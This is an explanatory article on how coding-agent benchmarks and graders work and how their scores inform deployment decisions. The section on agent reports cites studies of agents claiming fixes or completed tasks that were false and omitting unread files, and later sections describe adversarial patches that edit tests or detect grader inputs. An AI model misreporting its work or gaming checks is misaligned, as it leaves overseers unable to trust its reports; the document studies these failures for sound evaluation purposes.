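# Evaluation suites for coding agents and how their scores decide deployment

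## What is tested and what is decided

A coding agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read, edit, run and test code over many steps. A person gives it an instruction, and it works with little further direction until it has a change to hand over. One example is Copilot cloud agent, from the code-hosting company GitHub. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists fixing bugs, adding small features and updating documentation among the agent's jobs. Companies that use coding agents need to know how often the changes are good, so they give the agents test jobs whose results they can check. The scores help them decide which agent to use and how far to let it work unsupervised.

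Suppose a company's web application has a bug that lets visitors log in with the password field empty. An employee writes up the bug and assigns it to a coding agent.

### From instruction to release

The agent's instructions are the write-up, which developers call an issue, a ticket that describes a bug or a wanted feature. The agent opens the company's repository, which holds the code and its history, and starts a branch, where its edits don't affect the code everyone else uses. It finds the code that checks passwords, edits it, perhaps writes a test or two, and commits the result, saving it as a step in the history.

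Next it opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. Its page shows the discussion, commits, automated check results and line-by-line changes.

The next step is continuous integration (CI), the automated building and testing of software whenever someone proposes a change. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, it can include style checks, security checks and functional tests. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, CI jobs may have access to secrets such as passwords, so by default they do not run on the Copilot coding agent's pull requests until a person approves them. Waiting for approval delays the test results. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators skip the approval and accept the risk.

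In review, another developer reads the change and approves it or asks for corrections. GitHub does not count the approval of the person who gave the agent the job, so a repository that requires approvals needs a second person to approve the change. Merging then adds the branch to the main code. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* describes a common arrangement in which the merge button stays disabled until a reviewer has approved and the required CI checks have passed. A rule like this, which stops a change or a release unless a measured condition holds, is called a gate.

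The merged fix doesn't reach customers until it is released. Many companies automate this step, as GitHub's *Continuous deployment* describes. Release can have a gate too. For example, GitHub can hold a deployment until a person approves it, and fails the job if nobody does within 30 days. Some companies also release in stages. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. For example, the new login code might serve one visitor in a hundred for an afternoon while engineers watch for complaints and failed logins.

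### The login bug as a test case

CI can show that this one fix passes the company's tests, but to estimate how often the agent's next fifty fixes will pass, the company has to test the agent itself. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supplies most of the vocabulary for this.

A *task* is one test case, with a starting codebase, an instruction and criteria for success. If a developer has already fixed the login bug by hand, the company can make a task from the repository as it stood before the fix, the text of the issue, and some tests that a good fix must pass. Each attempt by the agent is a *trial*. Evaluators usually want several trials per task because a language model's output varies from run to run.

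A *grader* is a program, a language model or a person that judges a trial. Anthropic's guide uses a very similar bug as its example and attaches several graders to it. Two automated tests check that the application rejects an empty password and a missing one. A language model scores the quality of the code against a rubric, analysis tools scan the code for errors, and another check confirms that the security log recorded a blocked login. Most teams need fewer graders than this. Anthropic says coding evaluations typically rely on unit tests, which are small automated tests of single behaviours, plus a rubric for quality. The *pass rate* is the share of trials that the grader accepts.

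The developer's own fix becomes the *reference solution*, a change known to be correct. If it fails, the task or the grader is faulty, and the company should repair it before counting failures against any agent.

An *evaluation suite* is a set of tasks and graders meant to measure one kind of ability or behaviour. The login bug might be part of a suite of security fixes. The word "harness" refers to two pieces of software that are easily confused. The *agent harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and permissions. The *evaluation harness* runs the tasks, records what happens and computes the scores. Only the agent harness goes into production with the model.

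### How SWE-bench grades a fix

The now-standard way to turn old bug fixes into tasks comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They gathered about 93,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests, which left 11,407 candidates. They split each candidate into its tests and its fix, often called the gold patch, which serves as the reference solution. They then ran the tests without and with the fix, and kept a candidate only if the software installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. They also removed tasks whose tests called functions that the human fix had introduced, since nobody could guess the names from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks.

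A model receives the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, and returns a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The evaluation harness restores the old codebase, installs it, adds the held-back tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. Two lists settle the result:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check that the bug is gone.
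- *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both before and after. They check that the patch has not broken something else.

Every test on both lists must pass. A patch that cannot be applied scores zero, and a missing test counts as a failure. The median task has a single fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

The login bug shows why both lists are necessary. A patch that rejected every login would pass the fail-to-pass test, because nobody could get in with an empty password. A pass-to-pass test that logs in with a correct password would catch the mistake.

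OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent sees neither list. The agent can run the tests already in the repository, but it does not have the tests that came with the fix, so it cannot simply write code to satisfy them.

The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out some files and the model wrote a patch from them, so it was not working as an agent. The first agent built for the job, SWE-agent, reached 12.47%, according to the SWE-bench website. In 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for fairness, though OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. Newer benchmarks still use the two lists for grading.

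### Why the score belongs to model and harness together

A coding agent is a model running inside a harness, and its pass rate measures the two together. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a smaller version of SWE-bench with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, with a standardized harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares seven harnesses and reports differences of up to 24.3 points between harnesses running the same model.

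Scores depend on a harness's settings as well as on which product is used. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed only how one harness shortened old tool output and responded to stalled work. When the model's working context was small, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169.

Some of the big gaps between products deserve suspicion, because most comparisons run each pairing of model and harness only once. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an earlier finding that scores from ten runs of one unchanged agent can differ by up to 6 points. They ran seven models in three production harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the unchanged agent. No harness led on every model, but some pairings showed real effects, in opposite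 directions. The OpenCode harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another.

This weakens any claim that a harness improves every model. It strengthens the case for testing each harness and model together, since a result with one model does not carry over to the next. Liu and Han also note that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, so an agent can change while the name of its model stays the same.

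### What the agent reports and what it leaves behind

When the agent finishes with the login page, it reports that the bug is fixed and all tests pass. This report is part of the *transcript*, the record of everything the agent wrote and did during the trial. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer that the flight is booked, but for the booking to count, the reservation must exist in the database.

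Coding agents' reports often differ from the outcomes of their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real work sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports. This figure includes claims that go beyond the evidence as well as false ones, so it doesn't measure how often the code was broken. In one case, an agent announced a fix that would create missing database tables in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's routine was discarding every database command it should have run.

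Asking the agent to double-check may not help. In a session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked the agent to verify each item, and it confirmed that 10 of 10 tasks were complete. The developer's next message contained an error about a missing database column. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that agents doing review work left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs, and that most of those runs ended in a report that denied the gap or didn't mention it.

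Part of the explanation is that agents trust their own tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten agents long series of requests and ran hidden tests after each one. The agents submitted work as complete once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. When asked whether a finished implementation was correct, models were right 53% of the time, close to chance. A grader for the login task should therefore start the application and submit an empty password, rather than give credit for the agent's report.

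### Three decisions

Companies use scores for three different decisions, and a score that is good enough for one of them may be nearly useless for another.

*Adoption* is the choice of a model or agent. The company needs to tell candidates apart, so it wants a *capability suite*, made of tasks that agents often fail. The suite only has to rank the candidates, so it can be too harsh as long as it is equally harsh on all of them. The comparison should also include cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model were within 8 points of each other, but the number of tokens (the units of text that vendors bill for) per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

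*Replacement* is the decision whether a new version of the model or harness may take over from the old one. The new version might fix more bugs overall but start breaking login pages, so a higher average score is not enough to decide. The company also needs a *regression suite*, a set of tasks that the agent should nearly always pass, so that a drop in the score means something has got worse. The suite detects damage that an update does to the agent, unlike pass-to-pass tests, which detect damage that one change does to the application. Anthropic recommends moving tasks from the capability suite to the regression suite once the agent passes them reliably.

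*Permission* is the decision about which changes the agent may make and how much human approval each needs before it takes effect (its supervision level). Ranking agents doesn't settle this, because even the best one may fail too often for some changes. Suppose it passes 84% of tasks and fails about one in six. That may be fine for documentation, but in login code a single bad change could let strangers into customers' accounts. The company therefore has to decide separately for each *change class*, a group of changes that are about equally likely to fail and would do similar harm if they did.

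GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an AI reviewer whose approval can count toward the number of approvals a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can choose which file paths it covers. A company could allow automatic approval for its documentation folder but not for its login code. It would have to supply its own evidence for deciding which paths to include.

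Getting from a pass rate to permission for the agent to merge login fixes without human review takes a chain of claims:

1. A change that the grader accepts is *mergeable*, meaning that the people responsible for the code would take it, and it does no damage that the tests overlook.
2. The tasks are fair, the answers have not leaked into the model's training data, and the graders are hard to fool.
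3. There were enough trials that the pass rate would come out about the same if the company ran them again.
4. The tasks resemble the company's own code and the work its agent will do.
5. The model and harness in production are the ones the company tested, and it tests again when either changes.
6. The remaining checks, human or automated, catch enough of the bad changes.
7. For this change class, the company can afford the failures that still get through.
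8. Results in live use bear out the estimate.

A strong link does not make up for a weak one. The company could run the login task five hundred times and get a very precise pass rate. But if the tests only try the website, a fix can pass even though the mobile app still accepts an empty password, which leaves the accounts open.

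## Passing the tests and deserving to be merged

A fix for the empty-password bug can succeed by passing the tests or by being good enough for the maintainer (a developer who decides what goes into a codebase) to merge. Fixes often meet one standard but not the other, so a pass rate doesn't reliably measure the share of an agent's work that a company could use.

Suppose one agent fixes the login page by copying the application's forty-line password routine into the page's own code and adding a check for empty passwords there. The patch passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test, but the maintainer sends it back because anyone who later changes the password rules will have to remember both copies. Another agent adds two lines to the shared routine, so that visitors who leave the field empty see "Enter your password". The maintainer would merge this patch, but it fails because the held-back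 test requires "Password required", wording from the human fix that did not appear in the issue. If the aim is a mergeable change, the first patch is a *false pass*, a bad change that the grader accepts, and the second is a *false fail*, a good change that it rejects.

### What maintainers did with patches that passed

Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu and two colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, measured this gap in March 2026. They recruited four active maintainers by cold email, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The research group Epoch AI had already run five models on those tasks, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers reviewed 296 of the resulting patches.

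METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the repository in its historical state, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub much as they would any pull request. They did not know whether a person or a model had written it. They accepted the patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated its progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR could not keep CI working on such old versions of the code, so it instead told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. Nobody had prompted the agents to write proper tests, so METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which favours the agents.

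Patches that failed the SWE-bench tests counted as rejected without a review. This would understate the agents' results if the tests often failed valid patches, so the maintainers also reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue. The 31 patches were not a random sample, but false fails seem to have been much rarer here than false passes.

Reviewers are inconsistent too, and some may reject a good patch. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, so METR divides every maintainer acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept patches for 34% of tasks, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The automated grader accepts every human patch, so METR doesn't adjust its rates.

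After this adjustment, the maintainers' rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed.

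The size of the gap is less certain than the standard error indicates, because METR's margins don't include the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could easily be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would then be between roughly 16 and 30 points, which is large even at the low end.

Overly strict reviewers probably don't explain the gap between passing the tests and being mergeable. The maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so when they rejected one, they were mostly asking for finishing touches. METR also tried a laxer standard, counting any passing patch that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

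Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't resolve the issue or had bugs of their own, and others because they broke unrelated code. Other patches worked, but the maintainers objected to their quality, for example because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a news report on the study, stresses that many rejections were for functional errors rather than style. Better tests would catch those errors, but no test of the program's behaviour would catch the copied password routine.

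The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models. A company that looked only at pass rates would have missed most of these differences.

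The adjusted gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether pytest is a stricter project or just had a stricter reviewer.

METR also restated the result as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the automated tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length, but they give an idea of how far a pass rate can mislead someone deciding which tasks to delegate to a model.

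#### How far the result carries

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback. A human contributor who copied the password routine would get a comment, move the check and try again, and an agent might well do the same. METR says it has not found a limit on what the models can do, and expects better prompting to remove many of the quality problems. The study measures only first drafts. That is the right measure if a company wants to merge an agent's changes without review, but it is too harsh if a developer will read them anyway.

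The lack of CI probably mattered as well, since style checks would normally have flagged some of the faults before a person saw them. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which their own projects had merged.

The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and several generations have followed, so the 24-point gap is not a reliable estimate for current agents. The trend in the data is also too uncertain to extrapolate to them. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, which is weak evidence that the gap was widening. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test scores.

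### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a grader

Recruiting maintainers again for every new model would be slow and expensive. Instead, they can write down their standards once, in a form that software can apply. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built its FrontierCode benchmark this way. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, whose 150 tasks come from maintainers of 36 open-source repositories. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, much of it on the grading.

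Every task has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Some criteria are *blockers*, and failing any one of them makes the change unacceptable. The others cover qualities such as readability, which a maintainer would like but might not insist on. A patch that clears all the blockers passes, and its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. A login fix could pass but score only 60% because the code is hard to read.

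Ordinary held-back tests check whether the patch works, and commands check that the project still builds and meets its style rules. The other checks are meant to assess what the maintainers in METR's study had to judge manually.

FrontierCode also checks the tests that the agent is expected to write. The evaluation harness runs them on the original, unfixed code, where they have to fail. Lu and colleagues call this a reverse-classical check. If the agent's test for the login bug passes while visitors can still get in without a password, it doesn't detect the bug. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it isn't conclusive, because a test can also fail on the old code for a trivial reason, such as calling a function that didn't exist yet.

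Another check limits the scope of the change. The task's author can name files that the agent may or may not touch, and set a maximum number of changed lines. When limits on files are too coarse, a language model checks whether the edits stay within a smaller area, such as a single function. A login fix that also tidies thirty unrelated files would fail, even if every edit was harmless, because somebody has to read them all.

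A separate check handles the "Enter your password" problem. A tool called mutagent uses a language model to adjust the tests, or the application code around them, to match the names and wording the agent chose, and the harness then runs the adjusted tests as usual. SWE-bench left out some tasks of this kind. Adapting the tests keeps them usable, but a model that rewrites a test to suit a patch might also remove the part that would have caught a mistake in the patch.

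A language model grades qualities that no command can check, such as whether the code follows the project's design. It scores the patch on a written question, and the score has to reach a threshold. Evaluators need to check the model's scores against human reviewers' judgments before relying on them.

The rubric writers then each try to get a bad solution past their own rubric, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, and Cognition has Devin look for further tricks. They also write a valid solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. Finally, they write four solutions ranging from poor to excellent and check that the scores differ accordingly.

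#### The warning that one line gets right

One published task shows what a blocker can involve. jsonschema, a C++ tool, prints warnings from many places in its code, and the maintainer wants a single function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to handle them all. The function should add the prefix `warning:` automatically and always write to standard error, the channel programs use for diagnostics. The agent has to write the function and use it throughout the codebase.

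Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function, roughly like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it only for old schemas.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the first results, consistently sent only the opening line through the function and wrote the rest straight to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

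```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only for old schemas.\n";
```

Both versions print exactly the same text. The way Opus wrote it is nevertheless a blocker failure, so the patch scores zero.

A good argument for the rule is that developers write such a function so that they can later change how warnings behave in one place. If the project decides to send warnings to a log file, the maintainer's version will send the whole warning there, while Opus's version will send only the first line and leave the rest on the screen. The instructions also asked the agent to encapsulate all warning logs.

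But the same instructions require the function for every instance of `warning:` followed by a message, and the continuation lines lack that prefix, so an agent could reasonably conclude that they didn't count. The fault does no harm today, and a reviewer could get it fixed with one comment, but under FrontierCode's rule it is penalized as heavily as a patch that doesn't compile.

The requirement is fair, but whether the zero is fair depends on how the score is used. A zero is fair if the agent merges its own work, because nobody will write that comment and the fault will stay in the code until it causes trouble. If a developer reviews every change, a zero gives a nearly finished patch the same score as a useless one.

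#### Version 2.0 and who is keeping score

The first results, in June 2026, were low. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. The same month, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported 29.3% for Claude Fable 5, compared with the same 13.4% for Opus 4.8.

A revised version, 1.1, added a rule on internet use. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent may go online, but a run scores zero if it consults a source that contains the solution. In October 2026 came Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), with tasks from 55% more repositories and 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in 1.1. Cognition ran the same eight models on both versions and reports each at its best reasoning setting:

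| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

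The gap between the best and worst models was less than 11 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and is almost 28 on 2.0. Larger and harder tasks explain part of the increase, but extra blockers alone would also spread the scores. Suppose a strong model clears any given blocker 95% of the time and a weaker one 90%, and that the failures are independent. With seven blockers, the strong model passes about 70% of tasks and the weaker one 48%. With ten blockers, which is 43% more, they pass 60% and 35%. The strong model loses a seventh of its passes and the weaker one more than a quarter, even though each is as likely as before to clear any given blocker. A FrontierCode score therefore depends heavily on how many requirements the benchmark treats as blockers, and a drop from one version to the next doesn't show whether agents' work has deteriorated.

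Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means handling things an agent could be expected to work out without being told. For example, if a bug report describes one place in the code and the same bug also exists in a neighbouring place, a thorough agent fixes both. For the login bug, the second place might be the mobile app, which accepts an empty password just as the website did. Thoroughness can conflict with the limits on scope, because an agent has to guess which unrequested changes the maintainer would want and which would count as meddling. Human contributors also have to guess, but they can ask the maintainer.

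Cognition has a commercial interest in these scores. It sells Devin, and Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes how Cognition's head of research has tried nearly every Claude model in that product. SWE-2 in the table is Cognition's own model. Epoch AI lists Devin among the harnesses behind the 1.1 scores, along with Claude Code, Codex and mini-SWE-agent, so the table compares pairings of model and harness. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth on the new version, which suggests that Cognition did not design it to favor its own model. But outsiders can't check the rubrics, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop them leaking into training data.

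Lu and colleagues use the same 81% figure for two different claims about FrontierCode, so it needs to be read with care. At the top of their post, they say FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. Further down, they say it produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks, and they define misclassifications to include false fails as well as false passes. It would be a coincidence if 81% were correct for both. SWE-bench Pro is also an easy benchmark to beat on accuracy, since *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the original benchmark's 731 tasks.

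### Partial credit and patches that test the grader

If any failed blocker means a score of zero, an agent that did nine tenths of the job scores the same as one that did nothing. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) set out to preserve that distinction in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. They work for Toptal, a network of freelance specialists, whose engineers wrote 100 tasks in codebases they knew well. The instructions are short, with a median of 148 words, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

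Each task has a set of criteria with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. If $c_i$, between 0 and 1, is how well an attempt meets criterion $i$, its raw score is

$$S = \sum_i w_i c_i.$$

An attempt that fails a blocker gets either $S$ or a cap set for the task, for example 0.60, whichever is lower. Fourteen of the tasks also have *gates*, conditions such as leaving the repository's own tests alone, and failing one of those brings the score to zero. (These gates act on a score, unlike a gate in CI, which stops a change.)

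Suppose a login fix earns 0.90 on its criteria but fails a blocker because the mobile app still lets people in. It would be capped at 0.60 here and get zero on FrontierCode. A sloppier fix that earns 0.50 and fails the same blocker would keep its 0.50, which is already below the cap. The cap therefore mostly lowers the scores of strong agents, and the results support this. Without blockers and gates, Claude Opus 5.5 would have gained 3.7 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 1.1. These rules lowered the score of about one run in ten and did not change the ranking.

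Partial credit makes the ranking more informative, but the resulting score is easily mistaken for the share of changes that are ready to merge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, too close to rank, but only 26.6% of Opus's runs and 23.4% of Astra's earned full credit. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0%, with full credit on 3.8% of its runs. The full-credit rate understates how many changes are ready to merge, since a run can lose full credit over a minor criterion. The most useful figure for deciding whether an agent may merge its own work is the share of runs that clear every blocker and gate, which is close to what FrontierCode reports as its pass rate.

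Vrdoljak and colleagues also excluded and reran runs that hit the step or output limit, which affected 27 runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Excluding them is defensible when comparing models, but a company whose agent stops halfway through a job would count that as a failure.

The most reusable part of the work is the way it tests the graders. The evaluation software refuses to build a task unless the reference solution scores exactly 1 and two useless submissions score 0, namely the untouched code and a change that only adds a comment. Nearly half of the tasks also come with deliberately chosen patches:

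- *Alternative* patches solve the problem in a different way and have to pass. They expose graders that insist on the author's own solution. 35 tasks have them.
- *Lazy* patches do little or nothing and have to score low. 42 tasks have them.
- *Adversarial* patches cheat, for example by editing the tests, recognising the exact inputs that the grader uses, or switching off the feature under test. They have to fail, and 30 tasks have them.

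For the login task, an adversarial patch might reject the one username in the test and let everybody else in without a password. If that patch passes, the company knows before running any agent that its grader accepts a broken login. FrontierCode tests its rubrics with similar attacks. In both cases, though, the people who chose the attacks also wrote the grader or worked alongside its author, so they may share its blind spots. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge audit a sample of real runs and to publish how often it disagrees with the graders, which would be better evidence.

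The two benchmarks also define "mergeable" differently. Vrdoljak and colleagues told task authors to ask themselves whether they would merge the change, but the team distrusted language models as judges and gave them less than 1% of the total weight. Nearly all the remaining weight goes to checks on how the software behaves. A patch with the copied password routine could do well on such a task, while a FrontierCode task author could make the copying a blocker.

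### Whether merging is the right standard

The best reason to measure mergeability is that companies have to decide whether to merge an agent's patches. A working patch that the maintainer sends back has taken up a reviewer's time and hasn't fixed anything yet. Some tests also no longer distinguish the leading agents. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, frontier systems now solve almost every task, so the benchmark needs a separate set of hard tasks to distinguish them. METR's reviewers found functional faults that the tests had missed, so a reviewer's verdict is evidence about correctness as well as taste.

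However, maintainers disagree with each other and with their own projects' past decisions. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches, all of which had previously been merged. Agents can't be expected to satisfy maintainers more often than maintainers satisfy each other, and a company that relies on human approval as a safeguard faces the same inconsistency. A written rubric makes scores repeatable by applying one maintainer's view every time, but it doesn't settle whether that view is right. A different jsonschema maintainer, for example, might have approved the two-part warning and left a comment.

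A maintainer's willingness to merge a change is evidence that the change is good, but like passing tests, it can be wrong. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, often because Cognition's checks found subtle flaws in the original. In one case, an automated audit found a security hole in the accepted code, which Cognition reported to the project. A grader that assumed merged code was good would have rewarded an agent for reproducing that hole.

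METR points out that open-source projects may change what they accept as agents write and review more of the code. If they do, a score from 2026 would reflect a standard that maintainers no longer apply. Much of what maintainers now call quality exists to help human readers. If agents do most of the later editing, maintainers might stop caring about verbose code, or they might care more, because the few people still reading the code would have much more of it to read.

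These problems are a reason to separate requirements from preferences, not to go back to counting passed tests. Two developers at the same company may never agree on how readable a login fix is, but they can probably agree to block it unless it rejects an empty password from every client, leaves the existing tests alone and keeps the password rules in one place. If the company keeps a dated list of these requirements, it can update the list when its standards change and regrade last year's patches against it. It can then tell whether a later drop in scores came from a worse agent or stricter reviewers.

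## Maintenance, security and unwanted side effects

The graders described so far assess one finished patch. A login fix can pass all of them and still make the next change harder, contain a security hole, or come from an agent that emptied a database while working. To measure these problems, evaluators have to keep the agent working on the same code for longer, attack the code it writes, and check what it did besides producing the patch.

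### Many rounds on one codebase

The problems with a badly built fix appear only when somebody has to change the code again. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes its tasks from long stretches of project history. Each of the 100 tasks has an older and a newer version of a Python project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The agent has to develop the older version until it passes the newer version's tests. The tasks come from 68 repositories, and the human developers changed at least 500 lines of source code in each stretch. The published release now has 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

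The work takes up to 20 rounds, which are modelled on continuous integration (CI). In each round, the evaluation harness runs the tests, and an "architect" agent reads the failures and writes at most five urgent requirements. A "programmer" agent, normally the same model, edits the code to meet them without running the tests itself. The next round starts from the edited code.

The score counts passing tests. If the older version passes $s$ tests, the newer one $t$, and the agent's code $k_i$ after round $i$, the agent's progress at that point is

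$$a_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k_i - s}{t - s} & \text{when } k_i \ge s, \\[2ex] \dfrac{k_i - s}{s} & \text{when } k_i < s. \end{cases}$$

It is 1 when the agent has closed the whole gap and −1 when it has broken every test that worked at the start. EvoScore is a weighted average of this progress over the $N$ rounds:

$$\text{EvoScore} = \frac{\gamma a_1 + \gamma^2 a_2 + \dots + \gamma^N a_N}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N}$$

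With $\gamma = 1$ all rounds count equally, and a larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to later ones. Suppose the older version passes 80 tests and the newer one 100, and the agent's code passes 90, 85 and then 100 tests in three rounds. Its progress is 0.5, 0.25 and 1, so its EvoScore is 0.58 with $\gamma = 1$ and 0.71 with $\gamma = 2$. Grading only the final code would give it full marks, although at least five tests that passed in the first round failed in the second.

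A *regression* is a test that passed before a change and fails after it. The *zero-regression rate* is the share of tasks in which an agent causes no regressions. Chen and colleagues tested 20 models, the newest from early 2026. Most had a zero-regression rate below 0.25, meaning that they caused regressions in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models exceeded 0.5.

EvoScore measures maintainability less directly than it appears to. The rounds stop once all the tests pass, so an agent that passes them in the first round with poorly written code scores 1 and never has to build on that code. The architect also sees every failing test, which is more help than an agent usually gets when it works alone.

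### Agents that live with their own code

In SWE-CI, human developers designed the program that the agent inherits. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) instead starts the agent with an empty folder and makes it extend its own work. Its 36 problems have a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then extends it in stages to support JavaScript and C++, search by code structure, apply automatic fixes, and finally support three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it. The specifications describe only the program's outward behaviour, and each checkpoint starts a new conversation, so the agent knows its earlier decisions only from the code.

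Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* counts a checkpoint as strictly solved if the program passes all its tests, including those from earlier checkpoints. The best result on its leaderboard is 16.3% of checkpoints, from GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness. This is a harsh measure, because one edge case missed at the start can fail every later checkpoint. When only the new tests are counted, Astra passed 31.6% of checkpoints, and when only the tests of explicitly requested behaviour are counted, it passed 69.4%.

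Orlanski and colleagues also measure the code itself. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that comes from functions with a cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a function) above 10. To compute this share, they weight each function's cyclomatic complexity by the square root of its length in lines. As one program written by Claude Opus 4.7 eroded, its main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent gave each of seven options its own nearly identical pair of branches.

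Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 human repositories. It rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human projects. The comparison is loose because the agents' programs were small and written from scratch, while the human projects were established, but the agents' code also deteriorated faster.

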